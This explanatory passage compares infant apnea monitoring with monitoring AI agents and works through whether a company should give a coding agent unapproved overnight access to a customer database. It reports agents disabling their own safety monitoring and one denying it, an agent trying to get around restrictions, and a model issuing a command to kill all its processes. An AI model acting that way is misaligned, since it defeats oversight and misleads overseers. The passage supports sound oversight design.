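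Small differences in wording matter too. In 2003, the Academy recommended telling parents that monitoring "has not been proven to prevent" sudden deaths. But in the policy's abstract, it wrote that monitoring does not prevent them "in all circumstances," which a parent could take to mean that it usually does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's stated safety claims. Evaluators can do this properly only if the claims are precise.

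Developers fall furthest short on the fifth condition. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have described measure detection, and no developer appears to have published a plan to compare the damage agents cause with and without a monitor.

Deciding when to stop monitoring is harder for AI than for infants. Babies outgrow apnea of prematurity, so a few months without alarms are a reason to stop. If an AI monitor raises no alarms, the agent may be behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour, and the developer may soon replace the underlying model. A sensible rule would specify when to change the monitor or restrict the agent, for example when the model changes or the monitor catches too few staged incidents. OpenAI has paused a model after its monitoring revealed problems. It has also set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents, six business days for clear cases and 12 for those that need a minor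 investigation. But it does not seem to have published a detection rate below which it would reduce an agent's access.

The panel's advice on family choice is hard to apply to AI monitoring. Parents could decide for their own baby, but Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran a test with some safeguards off. A user's consent is not enough when an agent can reach other people's systems. The advice on financial conflicts is easier to apply, because a company that saves money on supervision should not leave decisions about monitoring to the people responsible for the savings.

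### A company that wants to give its agent more access

Suppose a company has a coding agent that reads its programs and proposes changes for an engineer to approve. A manager now wants to let the agent change the live customer database overnight without approval, because the company has installed a monitor that reads the agent's sessions and alerts an engineer.

A rough calculation shows how good the monitor would have to be. Suppose the agent causes $10,000 of damage a year at present. With wider access and no monitor it would cause $200,000, and the wider access would save $150,000 in staff time. The company comes out ahead only if the monitor prevents more than this share of the damage:

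1 − (150,000 + 10,000) ÷ 200,000 = 20 percent

If the database also holds private medical details, the expected damage without a monitor, including harm to customers, might be $5 million a year. The monitor would then have to prevent about 97 percent of that damage.

| Condition | Answer that supports wider access | Answer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Named harm | Unauthorised deletion or copying of customer records | Anything suspicious |
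| Deployments | Every session with access to the database, including tests | Most sessions, but not tests |
| Records | Complete, out of the agent's reach, and open to an outside reviewer | Flagged sessions only |
| Claim | The monitor and staff stopped 45 of 50 staged deletions | The monitor makes the agent safe |
| Test | Staged incidents at night with the usual staff, then a random comparison on low-risk work | A month without alerts |
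| End point | The old limits return with each new model until the company has repeated the test | Review when necessary |

Stopping 45 of 50 staged deletions is a 90 percent success rate, but with so few attempts the true rate could be from about 78 to 97 percent. That is easily enough for the first database if real incidents resemble the staged ones, but it is too weak for the one with medical details, even before allowing for thefts the testers did not think of.

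The company also has to check what else the agent could access. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one agent then denied doing so. An agent with wider access should not have permission to change its monitor.

OpenAI made a similar decision when it restored limited access to the long-running model it had paused. It had first added a monitor and replayed earlier cases, and had also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. Testing before widening access is much better than testing afterwards. But OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not attempt the same misbehaviour when a session is replayed.

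The severity grades are also debatable. One miss that OpenAI judged low-severity was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out. The invented company should grade such a command by what it would have done if it had run.

Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had resumed using a model that was still severely misaligned. The same objection would apply to the company if its agent kept trying to get around restrictions during the tests. The company would then have a reason to refuse wider access even if the monitor caught nearly every attempt.

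If the agent respected its limits and the other answers were good, the company could let it work overnight on a copy of the database without the medical details, and have an engineer approve the changes each morning. This would keep much of the saving in staff time. Once the company had tested its backups and a safeguard that blocks deletions before they run, it could give the agent direct access to the live database. The safeguard would be needed because a sleeping engineer could not respond to an alert in time. None of these answers would justify giving the agent access to the medical details, because the company could not undo a leak.
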